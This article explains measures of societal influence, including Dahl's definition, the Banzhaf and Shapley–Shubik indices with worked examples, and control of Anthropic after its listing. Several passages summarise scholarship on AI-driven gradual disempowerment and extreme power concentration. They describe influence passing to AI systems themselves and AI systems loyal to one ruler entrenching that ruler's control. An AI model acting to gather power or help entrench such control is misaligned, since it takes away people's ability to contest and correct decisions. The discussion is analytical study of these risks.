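# Measuring shares of societal influence: power indices and concentration metrics

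## What a measure of societal influence has to capture

Measures of societal influence estimate how much say each person, group or organisation has over what a society does. Political scientists calculate them from voting rules, competition authorities from market shares, and researchers on money in politics from records of donations. Other scholars ask country specialists to rate how widely political power is spread, or combine several indicators into one index. These methods developed separately and do not all measure the same thing. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures that researchers apply to networks of firms and states into six families, according to the idea of power behind each. Voting-game measures, for example, treat power as the chance of being the one who decides an outcome, while concentration measures treat it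 as an unequal spread of resources or control across a whole system.

Since about 2025, writers on artificial intelligence have put these numbers to a new use. If influence comes to depend on who controls capable AI systems, many people's share of it may fall. That could mean that a few players (people, groups or organisations that a measure treats as single actors) can now decide things without everyone else, or it could mean something much milder.

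### Power according to Weber and Dahl

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He recognized that this definition was broad, because almost any personal quality or circumstance might put someone in a position to impose their will. He used the term "imperative control" for the narrower case where a given group will probably obey a specific command. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only once its managers can give the smaller banks orders and expect them to obey.

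A probability is already a number, at least in principle, and the political scientist Robert Dahl tried to turn the idea into something one could calculate. For Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, A has power over B so far as A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". The amount of power is then a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the chance that B does it if A does nothing. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor asks politely, the chance stays the same, so M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him, it rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" the traffic to keep to the right also scores 0, because the drivers would have kept to the right anyway.

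Influence is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so it can't be read directly from a list of assets. Comparing two people's influence is harder still. Dahl pointed out that power varies in the range of matters it covers, the number of people it reaches and how much it changes the probability that they will act a certain way, and he found no valid way to combine these into one scale. He could make ten students turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought nobody could say who had more power until someone decided that students and drivers were comparable. Anyone who publishes a single figure for societal influence has made a similar decision, usually in choosing the weights or the data.

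Both definitions concern power over other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a rival tradition that defines power as an ability to act, or "power-to". In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff makes a related distinction between collective power, a group's capacity to reach its common goals, and distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom. Shares of influence concern distributive power. Better medicine and cheaper travel, by contrast, can increase everyone's power to do things without giving anyone more power over others.

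### Resources, votes, influence and benefits

In everyday speech, "influence" can mean the resources people hold, the formal votes they can cast, their influence over decisions or the benefits they receive. Weber and Dahl defined only influence over decisions, which is much harder to measure than the other three.

Dahl called resources the "base" of power and described this base as "inert, passive" until someone exploits it. A president's base includes patronage and the veto, but these don't affect a senator until the president promises a judgeship or threatens to veto a bill. Domhoff similarly treats wealth as a visible sign that a group has power, not as the power itself. Two people with equal fortunes can have very different amounts of influence if only one of them cares about politics.

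A person's share of the votes can also differ from their share of influence. If one shareholder has 51 of a company's 100 votes, another has 49, and a simple majority decides, the second shareholder cannot change any outcome. Official position can be an equally poor guide to influence, since people in leading positions sometimes have only formal authority, as Domhoff warns. Dahl imagined a company president whose officials carry out every new policy immediately, but who takes each policy from the head of the sales department.

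The main dispute is over benefits. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power, which depends on how much opposition you could overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful. Keith Dowding, another theorist, extended the idea by calling the owners of capital "systematically lucky". They get what they want without having to act, because elected governments with short time horizons will not move against them.

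Lukes and Haglund disagree. They argue that governments look after business because their chances of re-election depend on what business does, and that public policy cannot plausibly match one group's interests year after year by chance. They add that the Scandinavian countries, with their social democratic histories, distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power capital has must be partly a political choice. Domhoff cites a supporting study, which found that among Western democracies, incomes were more equal where voters had elected more social democrats since 1945.

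Lukes and Haglund are more convincing than Dowding on this point. A lasting pattern of benefits is decent evidence that somebody has power. But it isn't proof, and Barry's distinction still matters in individual cases. For example, a household can live comfortably on an allowance that the government could withdraw next month, without having any say in that decision.

Domhoff's practical answer is to combine four imperfect signs: who benefits, who governs, who wins when groups disagree, and who has a reputation for power. He trusts a finding most when all four point to the same group. Who wins comes closest to the definitions, but it is also the hardest to establish, because parts of a decision stay hidden and participants exaggerate or forget what they did.

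Even a perfect record of who wins would miss control of the agenda, because a bill that never reaches the floor produces no vote to analyse. Lukes and Haglund stress that powerful people can set the options and their drawbacks before any open contest begins, and that open opposition may then never appear. Powerful people can also shape what others want. Lukes and Haglund's example is the campaign to repeal the American estate tax, which Republicans often presented as help for small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny part of the assets taxed and the very rich stood to gain most. A farmer who comes to favour repeal is not resisting anybody, so a test based on resistance would not detect this power. Voting indices and market shares contain no information about either process. This is partly why Lukes and Haglund hold that every definition of power carries a moral and political viewpoint.

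### Two ways to halve a share

Suppose ten actors, including Ana, settle everything by majority vote. Each has one vote, which counts here as one unit of influence, so each has a 10% share. Ana's share is about to fall to 5%.

Ana's share of the votes might fall because ten newcomers join, each with one vote. The group now has twenty equal members, so she holds one vote in twenty and a majority takes eleven people.

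If instead nobody joins and Ben, one of the original ten, acquires ten more votes, the total is again twenty and Ana again holds one. But Ben now holds eleven, so he wins every vote alone.

Ana has suffered a relative decline in both versions. Relative decline is a fall in a group's share of influence, whoever gains and whether or not its absolute influence falls. Ana still has one vote, so her absolute influence has not fallen if one counts votes. Concentration is the gathering of influence in few players, so that they can decide without the others, and it happened only when Ben got his extra votes. To tell which version she is in, Ana has to look beyond her own position, at how the other nineteen votes are distributed and at the voting rule. If decisions took twelve votes instead of eleven, Ben would need any one of the other nine players to vote with him.

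In a harder version of the example, ten newcomers arrive with one vote each, but all of them work for Ben and vote as he tells them. If each person counts as a player, there are twenty equal voters, but if the newcomers count as Ben's resources, he is a dictator with eleven of the twenty votes. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in who counts as a player.

### Why AI raises the question

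AI systems are newcomers of this ambiguous kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for worrying about them. It starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state currently serve human wants tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence on people matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen these systems run without it.

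About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn wages. If AI labour replaces human labour, that money goes elsewhere by default, and production follows it. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave similarly. Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited how harmful a successful ideology could become. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others without anyone planning it, as companies that gain from automation spend the proceeds on policy and public opinion.

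Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have a shrinking role in economic decisions. Ordinary statistics would look excellent during relative disempowerment, because GDP would be growing fast and people might live well on capital income or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want new indicators, such as the AI share of GDP.

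According to Kulveit and colleagues, the influence that people lose may gather in a small group of humans, as with Ben's votes, or pass in effect to the AI systems themselves, as with the independent newcomers. With ten newcomers, the original members still hold half the votes, but with an eleventh they could lose a vote even when they all agreed. So a relative decline of humanity as a whole could be grave without any human having concentrated power. Power can also become concentrated without humanity as a whole losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores effective human agency from 0 to 1 and notes that the score does not show how influence is distributed among people, so a society in which one man gave all the orders might score quite well.

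One weakness of this argument is that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes of all such gradual scenarios. Another is that the line between people and machines may stay blurred for some time. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Such a team is hard to count as either human or AI, because the human in it may be producing work that no longer expresses their own values.

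Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, focus on cases where a few people gain power. They use Weber's definition of power and define the danger by three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political or military, or may consist of influence over what people know and believe. Second, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

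The components call for different evidence. Shares of computing capacity or money are evidence of acquisition, since they describe resources. Disempowerment of a majority depends on influence over decisions, so measuring it requires knowing what the majority can still block. Entrenchment is about whether power lasts, and a figure for a single date is almost no evidence of that. Ben's eleven votes would be far less alarming if the others could vote next year to take them back. Stead and Hobbs give reasons AI might remove that remedy. A head of state has always needed generals and senior officials who could turn against him, and AI systems loyal to him alone could take their place. Ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour, but that is no longer a threat once nobody needs it.

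*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Many companies might reach the frontier of AI, or competition might keep giving consumers good models. As a baseline, it reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

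### The order of work

Anyone measuring influence has to choose the concept, name the players, choose the data, calculate, and test the result, preferably in that order. A study by Dahl, James March and David Nasatir shows what each step involves and where such work tends to go wrong. Their concept was the M defined above, applied to how much a senator's support or opposition changes the chance that the US Senate passes a measure. Their players were the 34 senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954.

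Applying the concept required a record of what each senator did before a vote, including when he did nothing, and no such record existed. The researchers instead used recorded votes as a sign of each senator's earlier efforts. They compared senators in pairs, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy. Warren Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but came close to the bottom on taxes, so one overall ranking would have described him badly on both.

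Dahl tested the reading by inventing a senator who takes no position on anything, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. The method would put this "chameleon" in the highest rank, although he influences nobody. Dahl thought that observing what senators do before the roll call would fix the problem, but he doubted that anyone would ever have such observations in large numbers. He still kept the definition because it showed how the available measure was defective.

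The equivalent test for a claim about concentration is to apply the chosen measure to both of Ana's groups, the one with twenty equal members and the one with ten members in which Ben holds eleven votes. If the results are the same, the measure can support at most a claim of relative decline.

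## Computing the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices

Voting power indices measure how far a voting rule lets each player change the outcome. The two most widely used are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index. Both can be calculated from just a list of players and the voting rule, without knowing what the players want. For a small group, this takes a few minutes by hand.

### Voting rules as games

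Suppose the three members of a council hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, and none can pass one alone. As Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power*, all three therefore have the same power, even though the largest member has more than three times the votes of the smallest.

Political scientists describe a voting council as a simple voting game, which consists of a list of players and a rule for which groups of them can pass a decision. A group that can do so is a winning coalition. We write v(S) = 1 if coalition S wins and v(S) = 0 if it loses. The rule must meet three conditions: a proposal with no supporters fails, a proposal that everyone supports passes, and an extra supporter never turns a win into a loss.

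In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes add up to at least a quota. The usual notation puts the quota first, so the council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15]. The notation [2; 1, 1, 1] describes the same game, because the same coalitions win. Some voting rules, such as the one by which the US House, Senate, vice-president and president make federal law, cannot be reproduced by any set of weights with a single quota. The indices depend only on which coalitions win, so they still work for such rules.

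### The game with weights 50, 49 and 1

A player is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without them. The Banzhaf measure of a player i is the share of all possible combinations of the other players' votes in which i makes the difference:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The bracket equals 1 if i turns S from losing to winning, and 0 otherwise. The other players can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, including the empty one. The Banzhaf index divides each player's measure by the total for all players, so the indices sum to 1.

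Players A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and the quota is 51. B and C have 50 votes together, so every winning coalition includes A.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical players |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 99 | A and B |
| A, C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B, C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, B once and C once. Each player faces four possible combinations of the other two players' votes, so the Banzhaf measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. These add up to 5/4, and dividing by that total gives Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

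For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time, and find the player whose arrival first brings it up to the quota. The index is the share of all possible orders in which that player is i. As a formula it has the same bracket as before, with a different weight in front:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of players in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, the number of orders in which n players can arrive. Three players can arrive in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the running total goes from 50 to 99 when B arrives, so B reaches the quota. C reaches it in the order A, C, B, and A reaches it in the other four orders. The Shapley–Shubik indices are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

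The two indices differ on how far A is ahead, but both give B and C equal power, although B has 49 times as many votes. Either of them can complete a majority with A, and neither can do so without A.

### Penrose, Nassau County and Luxembourg

The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose worked out the main ideas in 1946. According to Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, Penrose defined the power of a vote as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In 1952 he doubled this figure, which gave what later writers called the Banzhaf measure. In the game above, A is on the winning side 7/8 of the time if everyone votes at random. That exceeds one half by 3/8, and doubling the difference gives 3/4 again.

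Penrose wanted to know how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. A citizen can decide how her own country votes only if everyone else there splits evenly, and in a large country the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Under Penrose's square-root rule, a country with four times as many voters as another therefore needs only twice the power in the assembly to give its citizens equal influence. Other scholars forgot his work on voting power for decades.

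The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published their index in 1954, unaware of Penrose's work. They used game theory to ask what share of a fixed prize each player could expect, whereas Penrose had asked about influence over outcomes.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that each person's vote should be worth the same as far as possible, and some local governments hoped to comply by giving representatives of larger districts more votes. Banzhaf studied the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose six members cast 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A proposal needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members could pass it, since the smallest such pair had 59 votes. One of them with the support of all three smaller members could reach only 56. The members with 21,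 2 and 2 votes therefore had no power, even though they cast more than a fifth of the votes.

Luxembourg was in the same position in the early European Economic Community. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, Luxembourg had one, and a proposal needed 12. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, so they could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would matter. The full count in Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* shows each large country as critical ten times, the Netherlands and Belgium six times each, and Luxembourg never.

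A country's voting power can rise even as its share of the votes falls. If a seventh country had joined with one vote and the quota had stayed at 12, Luxembourg's share would have fallen from 1/17 to 1/18. But its Banzhaf measure would have risen from 0 to 3/32, because the other countries' votes could then have totaled 11, one short of the quota.

Power doesn't always diverge this sharply from votes. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that if each state's representatives voted as a bloc, the large states would have more power than their numbers justified. Felsenthal and Machover found that power would have been almost exactly proportional to votes in the case he described.

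### Coin flips and common leanings

Banzhaf counted combinations of votes and refused to assume anything about how likely each one was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no reason to count all combinations equally. Counting them equally amounts to assuming that every other player independently votes yes or no with equal probability.

The mathematician Philip Straffin found a similar interpretation of the Shapley–Shubik index in 1977. It assumes that all voters have the same probability p of voting yes on a proposal, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One can think of p as the proposal's general appeal, which nobody knows in advance. The chance that a particular group of s players votes yes while the remaining n − s − 1 vote no is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. The average of this chance over all values of p is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in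 the Shapley–Shubik formula.

This is why the two indices gave A different results. A is critical unless B and C both vote no. If they vote by coin flip, both vote no 1/4 of the time, so A is critical 3/4 of the time. If they share a common leaning, both are likely to reject an unpopular proposal. Both then vote no 1/3 of the time, so A is critical 2/3 of the time.

The gap can be much wider. The table below gives both indices for Ana's original group of ten and for the versions with twenty votes.

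| Ana's group | Ana's share of votes | Her Banzhaf measure | Her Banzhaf index | Her Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal members, 6 votes to win | 10% | 24.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Twenty equal members, 11 votes to win | 5% | 17.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben has 11 of 20 votes, 11 to win | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben has 11 of 20 votes, 12 to win | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Ana's share of the votes is the same in the last three rows, but both indices differ between the group of equals and the groups that Ben dominates. In the last row, Ben needs one ally among nine people. If the nine vote by coin flip, they all oppose him once in 512 votes on average, so his Banzhaf measure is 99.8%. If they share a common leaning, they all oppose him one time in ten, so his Shapley–Shubik index is 90%.

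Both indices fail on the harder version of the example, in which the ten newcomers obey Ben. An analyst who lists the newcomers as separate players gets the second row of the table, with Ana at 5%. That figure is wrong because the newcomers do not vote independently.

Neither assumption is realistic. Felsenthal and Machover object that a common leaning makes voters behave like clones, so the result no longer depends on the rule alone. Penrose admitted that random voting does not match the facts as usually understood, but argued that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict. Independent coin flips are the better default for judging a rule before anyone knows what views the voters will hold. They are a poor guide to a group with stable parties, and Napel cautions that even a correct figure may help little in predicting a particular vote.

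Company shareholders provide some evidence about which index works better. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech calculated both for shareholders in a large sample of British companies and compared the results with what case studies and market experience had shown about when a large shareholder controls a company. The Banzhaf index reflected the differences between companies much better, and the Shapley–Shubik index did not meet his criteria. Leech pointed out that the Shapley–Shubik formula gives most weight to very small and very large coalitions, and that it's not clear why it should when the aim is to measure who can change the result. His evidence is indirect, as he acknowledged, because much shareholder influence takes place in private before any vote. It also covers only companies where no shareholder can take private benefits at the others'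 expense.

### Votes and ownership at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out rules that separate ownership from voting almost completely. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but generally no vote. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

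When a simple majority of shareholder votes decides, every coalition that includes the founders' company wins and every coalition without it loses. The company's Banzhaf measure and both of its indices are therefore 1, and everyone else's are 0. Player A in the earlier game had 50 votes out of 100 and needed an ally, but the founders' company needs none because it has an extra tenth of a percentage point. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, *Fortune*, 2026).

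Economic ownership is distributed very differently. At the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Each of the seven founders owns between 237 and 241 million ordinary shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), and together they own about 12.6% of the company.

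| | Share of the equity | Banzhaf measure in a general shareholder vote | Power over board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, through their company | 12.6% | 1 | Elects the directors whom the trust does not |
| Amazon | 14.6% | 0 | None |
| Google | 13.4% | 0 | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 0% | 0 | Elects a majority |
| All other shareholders | 59.4% | 0 | None |

If Amazon converted all its notes into shares, its stake would rise to 23.6%, but its voting power would still be zero. Issuing new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. In Ana's group, newcomers with votes of their own reduced everybody's share equally, but at Anthropic they dilute only shareholders who already have no power.

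The share price is consistent with the vote being worth nothing. In its statement on the listing, Anthropic (2026) reported selling Class N shares to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies at $83 each, the same price the public paid for voting shares. This is weak evidence, though, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when their owners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer.

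Treating the founders as one player leaves out a second game among the seven of them. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that they decide by majority how to vote their share, so any four control it. A founder is critical when the other six split three against three. That happens in 20 of 64 combinations, so each founder's Banzhaf measure is 5/16, and each has 1/7 of the power within the group on both indices.

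This game would change if one founder left, because the remaining six could tie. When no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. The Class A majority would then break every tie, making it equivalent to a seventh founder, with a Banzhaf measure of 5/16. But the founders own more than a sixth of the Class A shares, so the public would not hold this power alone. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

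The board is a third game. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, it had seven seats before the listing. Four were for directors elected by the trust, one of those four was vacant, and the chief executive broke ties. If all seven seats are full and each director votes independently, each has a Banzhaf measure of 5/16. With one seat vacant, the chief executive's tie-break counts as a second vote, which raises the chief executive's measure to 5/8 and lowers each other director's to 1/4.

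The vacancy matters even more if the directors vote in two blocs, because it leaves them tied at three each and the chief executive, whom the trust did not elect, breaks the tie. If the seat were filled, the trust's four directors would win every vote. However, directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them. The tie-break may also no longer apply, since loops expected Anthropic to change its charter again before listing.

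Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' power to the trust's as though they were percentages of the same vote. The trust chooses most of the board, while the founders win general shareholder votes. Employees also have some power through Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If overruling it requires the consent of both groups and nobody else, each group has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 on that question and the trust has 0.

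### Calculating large games

Listing every coalition or order becomes impractical as the number of voters grows. The US Electoral College has 51 members, which can form about 2 × 10¹⁵ coalitions. Numbers and Shapes gives more than 5 × 10⁵¹ possible orders, even if states with equal votes count as interchangeable.

Generating functions avoid listing every coalition by grouping coalitions by their total votes. For player i, the generating function is the product of the factors (1 + xʷ) for all the other players, where w is each player's number of votes. The coefficient of xᵏ is the number of coalitions of those players with exactly k votes. Player i is critical to the coalitions that fall short of the quota by no more than i's own votes, so adding the coefficients for those vote totals gives the number of times i is critical.

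For player C in the game with weights 50, 49 and 1, the product is:

(1 + x⁵⁰)(1 + x⁴⁹) = 1 + x⁴⁹ + x⁵⁰ + x⁹⁹

C has one vote and the quota is 51, so C is decisive only for coalitions with exactly 50 votes. There is one, which matches the count by hand. For B the product is 1 + x + x⁵⁰ + x⁵¹, and B's 49 votes are decisive for coalitions with 2 to 50 votes. Again there is one. The Shapley–Shubik index also requires the size of each coalition, which a second variable in each factor tracks.

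The computation grows with the number of players times the total number of votes, so the Electoral College, with 538 votes, takes a computer a fraction of a second. Companies with billions of shares are harder to compute. Rounding the holdings to whole percentages would make the calculation easy, but it would turn the founders' 50.1% into 50%, and the result would no longer show them controlling every vote.

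Sampling works for games of any size. For the Banzhaf measure, a program flips a coin to decide whether each other player joins the coalition, checks whether player i is critical, and repeats this many times. For the Shapley–Shubik index, it draws random orders of the players instead. With 10,000 trials, the estimate of a true measure of 5/16 has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Small players need far more trials for the same relative precision. If the true measure is 0.1%, the standard error after 10,000 trials is about a third of the measure, and reducing it to a hundredth of the measure takes about ten million trials.

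### What to settle before calculating

The analyst has to decide who the players are, and this choice matters a lot. Anthropic's founders, for example, can count as one player or seven. People who reliably vote together belong in one bloc, even if they hold their votes separately. The analyst also has to choose one type of decision, because the same people can have different powers over a merger, a board seat and a change to the charter.

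Both formulas assume that every player votes yes or no. If abstaining has a different effect from either vote, the game needs a third option, and the two-option figures can be wrong. An analyst using the Banzhaf approach must also decide whether to report the measure or the index. In a group of twenty equals, Ana's measure was 17.6%, but her index was 5%.

A large company may have many thousands of shareholders, of whom only the biggest appear in public records. Leech therefore calculated the indices twice, once assuming that as few holders as possible owned the unrecorded shares and once assuming that infinitely many did. If a shareholder's power is similar in both calculations, the missing data hardly matter. If not, it is better reported as a range.

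## Choosing between influence over outcomes and a share of the prize

Penrose had asked about influence, and Shapley and Shubik about a prize, but for more than forty years most scholars treated these as the same thing and argued over which index was the better measure. *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker, 1998) distinguished I-power, a player's ability to change whether a decision passes, from P-power, the share of the winners' gains that a player can expect to receive. An analyst has to choose between them before choosing an index, because a player can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

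### Coleman's objection

Shapley and Shubik set the value of a voting game at 1 and awarded it to any coalition large enough to pass a proposal, as if the winners had won a pot of money. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that committees usually decide whether to take an action, rather than facing "a division of the spoils among the winners". The action has consequences that the winners cannot divide among themselves.

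Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, had already discussed public nuisances such as water pollution, which show the difficulty of treating an outcome as a prize to be divided. If a council votes to clean up a river, the people who opposed the plan get clean water too. Coleman made an exception for party conventions that nominate a presidential candidate, since the winner can reward the delegations that backed him.

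Banzhaf had made a similar complaint in 1965, objecting that Shapley and Shubik's players try to maximize their winnings, which he thought an unreasonable picture of a legislature. But a year later he described his own measure as largely in agreement with theirs, and Felsenthal and Machover think Shapley may have influenced him. Shapley held that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff", and gave the United Nations Security Council as an example. That is hard to accept, because a Security Council resolution affects countries regardless of how they voted, and it also affects many that had no vote.

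### What each notion assumes

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes how voters behave under the two notions. Influence over outcomes assumes that voters care about policy. Each judges a proposal on its merits and ignores what the others intend to do, so the ballot can be secret. A share of the prize assumes that voters care about being among the winners. They bargain and reach a binding agreement before the vote, and the ballot has to be open so that they can check who kept the agreement.

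If power means influence, the obvious measure is the probability of being critical, which is the Banzhaf measure. It does not involve payoffs. At least five scholars or teams arrived at this measure or a close variant, most without knowing of the others' work, and Felsenthal and Machover count that in its favour.

The Shapley–Shubik index comes from the Shapley value, a formula for what each player can expect from a game whose players can split their joint gains. Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies a few conditions, including that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, that relabelling the players doesn't change their values, and that a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's values in each. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this proof doesn't cover voting games taken by themselves, because adding two voting games does not generally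 produce another voting game. Pradeep Dubey supplied a valid proof in 1975 by replacing the condition about sums with another, which Felsenthal and Machover do not find compelling.

According to Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, bargaining theory has no convincing model of how more than two players would divide a prize. The Shapley–Shubik index is therefore a weaker measure of a player's share of the prize than the Banzhaf measure is of influence. Felsenthal and Machover suspect that the notion of a prize share may have no consistent mathematical form.

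Confusing influence over outcomes with a share of the prize can lead to bad advice. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) discusses an argument by the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis about the European Union's Council of Ministers, which then had 15 members. The Banzhaf indices of four Mediterranean governments added up to about 32%, but a single bloc of all four would have had an index of just under 25%. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever vote as a bloc if they lost power by doing so.

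The percentages are Banzhaf indices, which are rescaled probabilities of being critical. If they were shares of a prize, the four governments would be giving up money by forming a bloc. But the bloc would have been critical 35.5% of the time, roughly three times as often as the largest of the four alone, so a government that wants to change decisions would have good reason to join.

### The case for reading both indices as influence

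In *I-Power and P-Power*, Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz reject the idea that each power index measures only influence or only a share of the prize. They derive the Shapley–Shubik index without any prize. They treat each order of the players as a ranking of committee members by how strongly they support a proposal, with the strongest supporter first. If one member votes yes, everyone ranked ahead of that member does too. The pivot is the member whose votes, added to those of everyone ahead, reach the quota, so the proposal passes exactly when the pivot votes yes. Each member's index is their chance of being the pivot.

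Conversely, the game theorist Guillermo Owen had shown that the Banzhaf index, like the Shapley value, can serve as a rule for dividing a prize. Turnovec and colleagues therefore argue that if the Shapley–Shubik index is about prizes, the Banzhaf index is too.

Turnovec and colleagues also object that a member's Banzhaf index can rise when it gives up votes. In a committee whose members have 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, with 9 needed to pass a proposal, the largest member's Banzhaf index is 9/19, or 47%. If that member permanently gives up one vote and the quota stays the same, its index rises to 50%. Its Banzhaf measure falls from 56% to 50% and its Shapley–Shubik index from 55% to 50%, as one would expect. They therefore advise against using the Banzhaf index without the Banzhaf measure beside it.

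That advice is sound, and they are right that a formula's history doesn't determine what it can measure. Machover himself accepts that the Shapley–Shubik index measures influence under Straffin's common-leaning assumption, though the measure then depends on more than the rule.

The pivot in a line of supporters always votes in line with the result but cannot always change it. Suppose twenty people with one vote each all support a proposal that needs eleven votes. The eleventh person in line is the pivot, yet if she changed her mind, the proposal would still pass by nineteen to one. The Banzhaf measure therefore remains the better choice for measuring influence in the strict sense.

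### Take-it-or-leave-it votes and bargaining

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) argue in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* that a voting rule alone is not enough to calculate how often a member is critical or gets the result it voted for. The analyst also has to assign a probability to every possible pattern of votes. Laruelle and Valenciano prefer to start from what a committee is allowed to do, and they distinguish two settings.

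A take-it-or-leave-it committee can only accept or reject proposals that come from outside. Each proposal is independent of the others, so members cannot trade a vote now for a favour later, and each votes for what it wants. Laruelle and Valenciano conclude that being critical, or decisive, is of no use to a member here because there is nobody to bargain with. Members care instead about success, the chance that the result matches their vote.

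A bargaining committee can rewrite a proposal before voting on it, and any winning coalition can enforce whatever it agrees. In this setting being critical gives a member something to bargain with. Under a few standard conditions, Laruelle and Valenciano show that a reasonable agreement is the one that maximizes

(x₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

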